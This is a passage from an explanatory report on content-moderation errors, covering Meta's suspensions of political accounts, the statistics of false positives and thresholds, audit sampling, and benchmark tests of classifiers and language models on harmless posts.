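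Nixon complained on X and shared a screenshot of the notice. According to Carbonaro, the notice said that the account, or activity on it, did not follow Meta's rules on "account integrity". With the election seven days away, she had 180 days, until 25 April 2027, to appeal before Meta would permanently disable the account.

Nixon said the account was back about an hour later, according to Ferguson. The 50501 Movement, a progressive protest group, said the suspension lasted well over an hour. The account was online again by early Wednesday, and McMorris (2026) described the suspension as brief in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*. Meta had not replied to Newsweek's questions when Carbonaro's article appeared that morning. Wallace reports that by 3 November the company had attributed the suspension to its automated systems.

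The notice narrows the possible causes a little, because rules on account integrity concern the account as a whole, so Instagram may not have objected to any particular post. An account that uses a politician's name but isn't the politician's main account could look like an impersonator, and a burst of posts from a rally could look like spam. A wave of hostile user reports would also explain the suspension. The public evidence doesn't favour any of these three explanations.

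### The Oversight Board's statement

On 20 October, a week before Nixon's suspension, the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs on the American and Brazilian cases. They expressed concern about "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's work on elections. In their view, Meta removes legitimate political speech during elections and also leaves up material that damages them.

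The co-chairs wrote that Meta's mistake-prevention systems, the extra checks meant to catch wrong decisions on important accounts, should have caught the No Kings error. They found it unclear why Meta had not fixed the problem much faster. They also questioned why the coalition's accounts were not covered by cross-check, Meta's programme of additional human review for selected accounts. They attributed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts in Brazil to overenforcement of Meta's fraud policies, and thought the company should have passed the decision to its internal experts.

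After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its election work. According to the co-chairs, Meta often publishes activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed, but still has no public measure of how well its enforcement works or where it falls short. Activity figures would include mistaken suspensions, such as that of No Kings, along with suspensions of real bots.

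In their statement, the co-chairs treat the American and Brazilian restrictions as enforcement failures and do not accuse Meta of favouring anyone. This gives some support to Meta's explanation, since the Board often criticises the company. But they issued the statement three days after the No Kings suspension, and it is not a ruling based on internal records. The Board thought Meta's safeguards had failed, but the statement does not establish why they failed for these particular accounts.

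### Repro Uncensored's count of takedowns

Other suspensions received much less attention. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The monthly average rose roughly sixfold, from about 18 to about 110. These counts do not include the three autumn cases, which happened later.

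The rise could mean that Meta is wrongly suspending more accounts, that more people have heard of the group and report their cases to it, or that the group is searching harder. Like press reports, the count can't give an error rate, and a takedown on the list isn't necessarily a mistake.

Some takedowns may also follow from electoral rules or court orders, since Meta gave regulatory compliance as one explanation in Brazil. The first step in interpreting Brazil's count would therefore be to sort the takedowns by legal basis. Meta denied political bias in its response to the Guardian and noted that users can appeal.

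### Technical error or political favour?

Critics see a pattern in these cases. Legum and Ferguson note that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and $5 million to his White House ballroom, and that the accounts it restricted belonged to his opponents or, in Lula's case, to a foreign leader running against the candidate Trump preferred. Legum also cites Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta said it had disabled their Instagram accounts by mistake too. Another possible explanation is that automated systems make many errors and journalists are now watching for errors of this kind.

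The donations suggest a motive but don't show that anyone acted on it. As with the lists of missing posts in Kerala, a list of Trump's suspended opponents can't show bias without an equally careful search for suspended supporters. Meta's errors have also affected politicians outside this pattern. In July, for example, Facebook blocked a video of Narendra Modi.

The 50501 Movement argued that two suspensions in the middle of political events suggested that Meta had not made a mistake. The timing is much weaker evidence than it looks, because software that reacts to surges in activity would act at the height of a rally, and so would someone who wanted to silence a campaign.

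Meta's later explanation for restricting the No Kings account modestly favours a technical cause. It named a particular tool, a type of activity and an approximate increase, all of which the coalition could compare with its own records. People inventing a cover story would usually avoid details that their critics can check. Meta may have changed its explanation because it was searching for an excuse, but the change would also fit a press officer giving the usual reason on a Saturday evening and engineers checking the records overnight. Even if Meta was right about the trigger, it could still have handled the account less carefully than others.

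Brazil is the harder case for Meta, because the company's account of the image tool and its employees' messages both indicate unequal treatment. But the prosecutors' argument that errors varied by candidate depends partly on whether the list of errors is complete. If six unrelated faults were each equally likely to hurt either candidate, the chance that all six would hurt Lula would be 1 in 64, which would be a good reason to doubt that they were random. But if there were twelve faults, six for each side, and Lula's campaign listed only its own, the list would look the same. The complaint from Bolsonaro's campaign makes this possibility worth checking, though a campaign accused of having an unfair advantage also has an obvious reason to complain.

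Outsiders can check individual incidents more directly. If view counts froze in more than 100 countries, users far from Brazil should have noticed, and if the tool failed worldwide, advertisers elsewhere should remember the day. Such evidence would largely clear Meta on those two points. Neither fault would explain the recommendations for Bolsonaro's channels, so outsiders would also want to know whether the software had recommended Lula's channels as often.

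A company can also favour one side without anyone ordering a suspension. If Meta gave one side's accounts extra human review and overlooked the other's, most mistaken suspensions would fall on the overlooked side, even if every one was a technical error. This is why the Board's question about cross-check matters, as does the speed of correction. A company that restored one party's accounts in ten minutes and another's in three hours would be favouring the first, even if the same software had suspended both by accident.

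Governments sometimes ask for removals and get them. In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta did so, according to Legum. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. Meta did not answer and referred him to Stone's explanation of the Claude tool. This isn't evidence that the administration contacted Meta, but in the Kerala case the company had said that neither the state government nor the chief minister had asked for the removals.

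To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would need the internal record of each restriction, showing which system acted, what it measured, what the limit was, when any person became involved, and whether anyone had recently changed the limit or the account's protections. They would also need any requests about the account from governments, parties or Meta's own policy staff. An automatic trigger under a limit that had been in place for months would be strong evidence against a deliberate suspension, while a manual action, or a limit changed for one account the day before, would be strong evidence for it.

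Detecting unequal treatment would also require a comparison. For No Kings, researchers would need to look at every account that the same security rule suspended on 17 October, and at accounts that stayed online despite equally sharp surges in readership. If conservative groups with similar surges were also suspended, Meta's explanation would be much stronger. If they stayed online, researchers would need to check whether those groups had extra protection and who decided to give it to them. With larger samples, researchers can also test for political bias statistically.

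If Meta kept its promise, its staff recorded every automatic restriction on the two Brazilian campaigns' advertising accounts from 20 October, with the time and outcome of each review. Those records would cover only advertising in the last few days before the runoff, but the court could still use them to compare how often Meta's systems wrongly restricted each candidate's accounts and how long each candidate waited for a correction.

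## Why rare errors still produce many wrong removals

A moderation system that judges nearly every post correctly will still remove many harmless ones, because harmless posts vastly outnumber posts that break a rule. Mistakes like the ones in Keralam, Brazil and the United States can happen even when a system isn't unusually error-prone.

On a hypothetical platform with 1 billion posts, 0.1 per cent, or 1 million, break a rule. The platform's system catches 90 per cent of the violations, wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 1,000 and removes everything it flags. It therefore removes 900,000 posts correctly and 999,000 of the 999 million harmless posts wrongly. Precision is about 47 per cent, so more than half of the removed posts broke no rule. If the system wrongly flags only 1 harmless post in 10,000, wrong removals fall to 99,900 and precision rises to about 90 per cent.

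The general formula is

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence of violations, d is the detection rate (the share of violations the system catches, which researchers call recall) and f is the false positive rate.

When violations are rare, precision depends mostly on how f compares with p × d. In the example, the system correctly removes 9 posts in every 10,000, so a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 gives about one mistake for every nine correct removals. If the same system enforced a rule that only a tenth as many posts break, it would make about as many mistakes but only a tenth as many correct removals. Precision would drop back to about 47 per cent, and it can fall in the same way when users start breaking a rule less often.

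Facebook's precision averaged about 91 per cent at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is close to the precision in the second version of the example, but many combinations of prevalence, detection rate and false positive rate would produce the same figure.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to how many removals are wrong. If 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 1,000 can be 99.89 per cent accurate, but a system that never removed anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It caught only 33 per cent of the toxic comments, and only 58 per cent of its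 removals were correct, yet its accuracy was nearly 95 per cent.

Even highly accurate moderation makes many mistakes when the volume of posts is large. In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, the technology writer Mike Masnick calculates that 99.9 per cent accuracy on the 350 million photographs uploaded to Facebook each day would still mean 350,000 daily mistakes. That figure includes both wrong removals and missed violations. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, counts only wrong removals. At 99 per cent precision, 1 million removals include about 10,000 mistakes, and at 98 per cent the number doubles to about 20,000.

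### Choosing a threshold

The improvement from 1 wrong flag in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 assumed that the system still caught 90 per cent of violations, which requires a better classifier. A platform that only raises the threshold on its existing classifier will also miss more violations. The following figures, again invented, show the effect on the same billion posts.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Wrong removals | Violations missed | Precision |
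|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 999,000 | 100,000 | 47% |
| Middle | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 99,900 | 300,000 | 88% |
| High | 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 9,990 | 600,000 | 98% |

Raising the removal threshold from low to middle spares about 900,000 harmless posts and misses 200,000 more violations. Raising it from middle to high spares only 90,000 more harmless posts and misses another 300,000 violations. Someone who thinks a missed violation is three times as bad as a wrong removal should support the first change and oppose the second.

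Mark Zuckerberg described this trade-off in January 2025 when he announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," he said, but Meta would also accidentally remove fewer innocent people's posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported that its US mistakes had halved while the prevalence of violations was largely unchanged in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* covered the exceptions.

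Tests on real posts suggest that the choice is at least as hard as in the table. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that about 0.29 per cent were hateful. No classifier had a threshold that gave both high precision and a high detection rate in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, a large language model, caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging far too many others.

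The best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. Because hateful tweets are so rare, a platform that removed everything in that band would take down roughly 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one. Many of the non-hateful tweets would be offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group.

The social network Bluesky errs in the other direction, missing most harmful posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, a 2026 audit, checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and found that 84 per cent deserved their labels. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had labelled only 22 per cent of the harmful ones. Even among posts that Bluesky's moderators had manually labelled "rude", only about half met the definition.

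### The case for accepting wrong removals

People whose posts are removed can complain to journalists, but people harmed by a post that a platform missed often don't know that a removal threshold was involved. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, including several that openly called for mass violence against protected groups. They cite research that associates exposure to online hate with worse mental health and with attacks on refugees in Germany.

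The case for accepting some wrong removals is strongest for child abuse. Meta said that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the third quarter of 2025. More than 486,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes enticement and cases where a child seemed to be in immediate danger. Missing 1% of the reported cases would have meant about 20,000 fewer reports in three months. Some of those reports might have prevented abuse, which can't be reversed the way the removal of a greeting can.

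If missing a violation is k times as bad as removing a harmless post, the platform should remove any post whose probability of being a violation exceeds 1/(1 + k). If missing a threat is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless post, the threshold is 1 per cent. About 99 in 100 posts scoring just above that threshold would be harmless, but removing them all would still be the right policy for anyone who accepts those weights.

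A model with few false alarms may also be missing hostile posts. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which one such model let through. The statement contains no slur or swear word, and a system that reacts mainly to those will leave most greetings alone but miss a lot of real hostility.

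These arguments justify many mistakes in the search for threats and child abuse, but far fewer under the spam rule, which is the most likely to catch a mass greeting. Letting a duplicated Onam message through does almost no harm. The harm from a wrong removal also varies, and suspending a campaign's account on the day of its rally is much worse than hiding one holiday picture. Platforms can account for these differences by setting a different threshold for each rule and each penalty.

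Platforms can also send uncertain posts to people instead of removing them. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, human reviewers checking the highest-ranked English tweets could prevent 80 per cent of exposure to hate at a cost of about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue. The law professor Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that moderation at this scale always involves error, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. For holiday greetings, missing some spam is usually better than removing harmless posts.

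### Why audits miss greetings

Platforms estimate precision by having people re-examine a random sample of removals, a method that Meta's *Precision* page describes. This works well for overall precision but poorly for a small category such as greetings.

Suppose 50 million of the harmless posts in the example are greetings, and the system wrongly flags them at the same rate as everything else, 1 in 10,000. It would then remove 5,000 greetings out of about 1 million removals. A random audit of 1,000 removals would include about five greetings, and could easily include only one or two by chance.

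If a faulty update tripled the error rate for greetings, 15,000 of them would be wrongly removed, and overall precision would fall from 90.0 to 89.1 per cent. Auditors checking a sample of 1,000 removals probably wouldn't notice, because the margin of error is almost two percentage points either way. About 15 of the removals they read would be greetings, spread across festivals and languages, and nobody would see a pattern unless they counted greetings separately.

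Breaking the figures down by group can still hide high error rates in small groups. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, the company measures precision for narrower groups of removals, multiplies each by the number of removals in the group and adds up the results. Where a group has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group. If half of the spam removals in a small language were mistakes but 95 per cent of spam removals overall were correct, Meta could record an error rate of 5 per cent for that language.

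An audit of removals also can't give a false positive rate for greetings, because it leaves out the greetings that stayed up. Measuring that rate requires a sample of all greetings, removed or not. If the true rate is f, the chance of finding no errors in n greetings is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below 1 in 10,000, that chance must be at most 5 per cent when f is 1 in 10,000, so n must be about 30,000. If the sample contained one error, it would need to include about 47,000 greetings. Separate answers for 20 languages would take at least 600,000 greetings.

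Even then, the result is only an upper limit. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent of its true value, the standard Wei and colleagues use, would take about 960,000 greetings. Meta also says on its *Prevalence* page that, for very rare violations, it often finds too few examples for a precise estimate and can give only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000 for terrorist propaganda.

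A platform can find these mistakes with less work than outsiders can, because it knows which posts it removed. It could search its 1 million removals for festival words and pictures. Suppose this finds 10,000 posts, half of them wrongly removed greetings and half scams disguised as festive offers. An audit of 1,000 of these would find about 500 mistakes, compared with about five in a random sample of 1,000 removals.

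Wei and colleagues apply a similar idea to missed violations. A classifier sorts posts into bands, auditors sample some bands more heavily, and weighting keeps the overall estimate unbiased. In their simulation, the best version halved the labelling work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a daily system built on the same principle. To use this approach for greetings, though, someone at the company must first suspect a problem.

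### When one error hits thousands of posts

In media matching, one wrong entry in the bank of banned media affects every copy, as the Oversight Board found with a cartoon about the Colombian police. The arithmetic so far, which assumes that each greeting is judged independently, therefore doesn't apply to media matching.

Suppose the 50 million greetings use 5,000 popular pictures, each appearing in 10,000 posts, and each picture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being added to the bank by mistake. The average is still 5,000 wrong removals per festival, but about six festivals in ten have none, and the rest have at least 10,000. An audit of 30,000 greetings that found no wrong removals would be good evidence about this year's festival but very weak evidence about next year's.

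Even a correct entry can cause errors when software matches it to similar images. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, fact-checkers correctly labelled a doctored photograph that made his Secret Service agents appear to smile. Meta's software then also labelled the genuine photograph because the two were nearly identical (Kaplan, 2024, *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*).

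Language models can also make the same mistakes, which matters when a platform uses one model to check another. Suppose each of two models wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same post once in a million. But if the second model repeats half of the first's mistakes, both will wrongly flag 1 harmless post in 2,000, so the extra check removes only half of the errors.

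Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built them. Moderation has only two verdicts, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to it, but buying a second model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check.

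Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it shares with them. This is a risk for any audit that uses a language model to label its samples. Human auditors aren't fully independent either. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, the audit will overstate precision and fewer appeals will succeed, so neither measure will reveal the error.

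### Language that appears for a few days a year

Festivals change the share of posts that break the rules. Suppose a platform normally receives 100 million posts a day, including 100,000 violations, and a festival adds 50 million harmless greetings. If the software still catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly removes 1 in 10,000 harmless posts, wrong removals rise from about 10,000 to 15,000, and precision, the share of removals that are correct, falls from 90 to 86 per cent. Meta lists seasonal spikes among the reasons its count of wrong removals can rise. Scammers are also busy at festivals, however, and more real violations would push precision back up.

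The false positive rate may also rise because the training data contains few festival posts. If a company trains a classifier on 100,000 posts spread evenly over a year, and one in 10,000 is about a particular regional festival, the classifier has about ten examples to learn from. The shortage is worse in languages with little training data overall. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts about Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, notes that moderation errors are typically high in these languages because resources are limited.

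Research on changing language supports this concern indirectly. Hate speech classifiers do much worse on text from a period far from their training data, according to the studies summarised in *HALTT* (2026). *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2011 to 2022 and on newly coined words, to measure changes that fixed benchmarks miss. These studies show that unfamiliar language causes errors, but they follow hate speech over years, so they don't measure how many errors Diwali or Christmas causes.

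A large language model has probably read many Diwali greetings before it moderates any, so a scarcity of such posts should affect it less. Even so, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of inoffensive content with positive or event-related wording that at least one model wrongly flagged as unsafe. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

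One remedy is to give the classifier the date. *Seasonal Averaged One-Dependence Estimators* (2020) uses each article's date to help sort news stories by topic. A moderation system could similarly treat red powder in photographs as less suspicious during Holi. But scammers could easily exploit a general relaxation on feast days, since they know the dates too.

### Past mistakes in the training data

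Software trained on reviewers' decisions can learn to repeat their mistakes. Suppose hurried reviewers wrongly removed 60 of 100 Diwali posts that joked about "atom bombs", a type of firecracker. A classifier trained on those decisions would give similar jokes a 60 per cent chance of breaking a rule. If the company removes every post rated above 50 per cent, it would remove all of the next 100 jokes. If it then added those removals to the training data, 160 of the 200 jokes would be labelled as violations, and the next version would put the chance at 80 per cent.

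*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data that includes its past outputs can make it more useful overall while amplifying its biases, and that the amplification stays limited if the outputs keep the same proportions as the data. In the Diwali example, keeping the same proportions would mean removing 60 of every 100 jokes at random, which no platform could defend to its users. A more practical safeguard is to keep automatic removals out of the training data until a person has checked them. The experiments covered images and language generation rather than moderation, so the size of the effect on a platform is unknown.

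Moderation records have gaps as well as errors. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for sending difficult cases to a panel of moderators, notes that most logged cases record one person's decision and that moderators choose which cases to take. Reviewers on a large platform likewise see mostly the greetings that software or users have flagged. If they review 6,000 of the 50 million greetings and wrongly remove 1,000, one in six logged greetings is labeled a violation. A company can correct this imbalance by adding a random sample of ordinary posts to the training data.

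Testing the classifier on posts from the same log won't expose the problem, because a classifier that repeats the reviewers' mistakes will score better than one that correctly leaves the firecracker jokes up.

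## Tests of moderation systems on posts known to be harmless

Logs of past moderation decisions include reviewers' mistakes, so researchers who want to count false positives usually build their own set of posts. They write short posts or collect real ones, and have several people agree on the correct label for each. They then run the posts through a moderation model and calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts in the set that the model flags. Sorting the posts by type shows which features trigger the mistakes.

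### HateCheck and the dialect finding

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this kind. The team reviewed earlier research on hate speech detection and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They then wrote 29 functional tests, each a batch of short English sentences that checks one ability of a detection system. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others built from the same template. That left 3,728 sentences, 1,165 of them harmless.

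The team tested two commercial filters, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two versions of the early language model BERT trained on different sets of labelled tweets. The table shows the percentage of sentences that three of the four systems got wrong.

| Type of sentence | Perspective | BERT (one version) | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 15.9 | 79.4 | 0.0 |
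| Harmless: praise of a group | 46.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless: rejection of hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 96.2 | 87.2 | 3.8 |
| Harmless: quoting hate to denounce it | 84.4 | 73.4 | 20.2 |
| Harmless: swearing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All hateful sentences (missed) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 91.0 |

Perspective and BERT could distinguish ordinary swearing from abuse, but they wrongly flagged most sentences that included a hateful phrase in order to reject it. A politician who condemned an attack on worshippers in similar words, or anyone who greeted a religious group warmly by name, would have been at high risk of a wrong flag. SiftNinja passed most of the harmless sentences, but only because it flagged very little, and it missed 91 per cent of the hate. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate.

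Passing HateCheck shows less about a moderation system than failing it does. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good score on one of its 29 tests only rules out one particular weakness, and none of the tests concerns festivals.

A year earlier, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had found a bias based on dialect rather than on naming a group. They trained classifiers on two large sets of tweets labelled by paid annotators, and used software to infer each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that annotators had not marked offensive, one classifier wrongly called 46.3 per cent of those in African American English offensive, against 9.0 per cent of those in the English more typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3 against 87.5 per cent, probably because annotators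 had marked so many of them offensive that calling one offensive usually matched their label.

The annotators' labels were part of the problem. In a second experiment, new annotators rated 1,351 tweets. With no prompting about dialect or race, they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their ratings. This share fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The false positive rates above may therefore be too low, because a harmless tweet that both the annotators and the classifier misjudged counts as a correct flag.

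Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate and flagged too many posts that countered hate speech, while missing hate that avoided explicit terms. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that most of the tools tested were still biased against African American English expressions.

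### Changing one word in a greeting

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model treats greetings to different religious groups equally. They collect 1,000 greetings such as "Warm wishes to all our Muslim friends on this holy day" and copy each one, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian". They leave out greetings that name a festival, because changing "Happy Eid to our Muslim friends" to "Happy Eid to our Christian friends" does more than change the group being greeted. It also pairs that group with another religion's festival.

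The model then judges all 2,000 posts. Suppose it flags neither version in 960 pairs, both in 10, only the Muslim version in 24 and only the Christian version in 6. The false positive rates are then 3.4 per cent for the Muslim versions and 1.6 per cent for the Christian versions. The 30 pairs in which the model flags only one version are the evidence about the word's effect. If the word made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance about once in 700 tests.

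Running the unedited greetings twice would also help. If some verdicts change without an edit, part of the 30 mismatches is noise. A thousand greetings written by different people would be much stronger evidence than a thousand made from twenty templates, because one odd template could produce dozens of mismatches.

The same design can test the effect of a name or a party. The researcher signs each greeting "from the Congress party", "from the BJP" or with no party. They need the version with no party to tell whether one party's name raises the risk of an error or the other's lowers it. The effect of language is harder to test because a Malayalam translation also changes the script, the length and often the tone. Native speakers would have to confirm that each version is an ordinary greeting. Many people also type Malayalam in Latin letters, which deserves a separate test.

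Even when the model flags none of the greetings, the researcher can still compare their scores. If changing one word raises a greeting's score from 0.05 to 0.50, some services would flag it and others would not. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inferred that OpenAI's moderation service flags text that scores above about 0.40, while Mistral's flags text that scores above 0.629.

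### Language models on real posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested current models on 4,000 real Bluesky posts, many with pictures. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. A quarter of the posts were a random sample of the whole network, and only 2.7 per cent of those were unsafe, a category that includes adult content. The table shows how the models did on this random sample when given the full policy. The last column is a rounded estimate based on each system's precision and the number of posts it flagged.

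| System | Precision | Unsafe posts caught | Harmless posts flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 65 |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 320 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0 |

The researchers conclude that language models can greatly outperform Bluesky's deployed system, and the models do so on a measure that balances precision against detection. But Bluesky's system did better at leaving harmless posts alone, making no wrong flags in the sample because it flagged only a handful of posts. Even Gemini 3.5 flagged about 1.5 per cent of harmless posts, a rate that would produce about 15 million mistakes on a billion harmless posts. A platform would presumably set a threshold instead of acting on every flag. The sample is also small, and the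 difference in precision between Gemini and Gemma amounts to about ten posts.

Another quarter of the posts came from 194 verified accounts of news organisations, governments, universities and charities. The first four models in the table flagged none of these when given the full policy. This is the most reassuring result for an office like the Keralam chief minister's, because its greeting would have resembled these posts. But with no errors in 1,000 posts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 150,000 wrong flags on 50 million greetings.

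Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies, flagged 15.3 per cent of the verified accounts' posts under its own categories and 4.5 per cent under Bluesky's policy. The general model it was built from flagged 2.0 per cent. A company that chooses a moderation model because it is labelled a safety model could therefore end up with more wrong flags.

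Models flagged the most posts when their instructions gave only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories. Adding the detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of flags. Replacing the rules with examples of past decisions had mixed results. GPT-5.6 then flagged 0.9 per cent of the verified accounts' posts, and Gemma's precision on the random sample fell from 42 to 31 per cent. The examples came from Bluesky's own system, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of that system's past labels, so some examples may have led the models to repeat its mistakes.

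Smaller and older models can be much more erratic. On *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless items and missed only 8 per cent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 per cent of harmless items and missed 54 per cent of harmful ones. Even the more balanced models flagged harmless items more often in a set of questions that only sound dangerous than in a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. False positive rates from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

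Models in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* wrongly flagged event-related texts even though they had been given a clear rule to flag a text only if its sensitive expressions were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. The paper suggests that the models sometimes fall back on broad safety habits instead of applying the rule.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines which topics models tend to associate with toxicity. For each model, the researchers collected up to 5,000 harmless comments that it had called toxic, all under ten words long and free of offensive terms. They then asked the model to describe the likely speaker and situation behind each comment, and looked for recurring topics. The method suits greetings, which are similarly short. However, the model described these scenarios after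 giving its verdict, so they may have played no part in it.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models with the same error rate can make their errors on different posts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* by training one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples, and kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a published version. On 34 per cent of the test sentences, at least one copy labelled the sentence toxic and at least one labelled it harmless. In a second family of 16 models, the figure was 24 per cent.

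Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges who flip a coin in a third of their cases, and argue that it violates the right to have speech restricted only under a rule. The comparison overstates the randomness. A sentence counts as contested if even one of the 35 copies disagrees with the rest, so the 34 per cent figure can only grow as researchers train more copies. Two copies disagreed on 8.3 per cent of sentences on average. The researchers estimate that on a typical contested sentence, about 86 per cent of the copies gave one verdict and 14 per cent the other. Other researchers have proposed taking a majority vote across several copies, which would make many of these verdicts more stable.

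The test sentences also came from sets designed to be difficult. On one set, the published model was right only 58 per cent of the time, not far above guessing, so it is unsurprising that the copies disagreed there. They should disagree less on ordinary greetings. But the copies also disagreed on some sentences on which all the human annotators agreed, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

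The 8.3 per cent is the more useful number for a platform that replaces one model with a retrained one. If the overall error rate stays the same, the change looks harmless in testing, but the new model may flag posts that the old one allowed. Meta attributed the August removals in Keralam to an error during an update to its AI software, although no public evidence shows that the error was of this kind.

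Models from different companies disagree more visibly. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences that varied only in the target group, the claim and the strength of the language. The set included 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones about 125 groups. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. An average of 0.1 could come from low scores on every sentence or very high scores on one in ten, and only the second would lead to wrong removals.

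Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan average scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's scores depend mainly on the group and OpenAI's on the sentiment. People may reasonably prefer Mistral's approach for the Klan, but it would be a serious problem for a greeting that named an ordinary religious or political group if the model had learned to associate that group with hate.

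Human judges disagree about some of these cases too. Majumdar and colleagues took posts that two models had classified differently and had two people judge which model was right. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the two people agreed on the better decision only 40 per cent of the time. A false positive rate for the "rude" category therefore depends a good deal on who decides which posts are rude.

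### Party labels and political content

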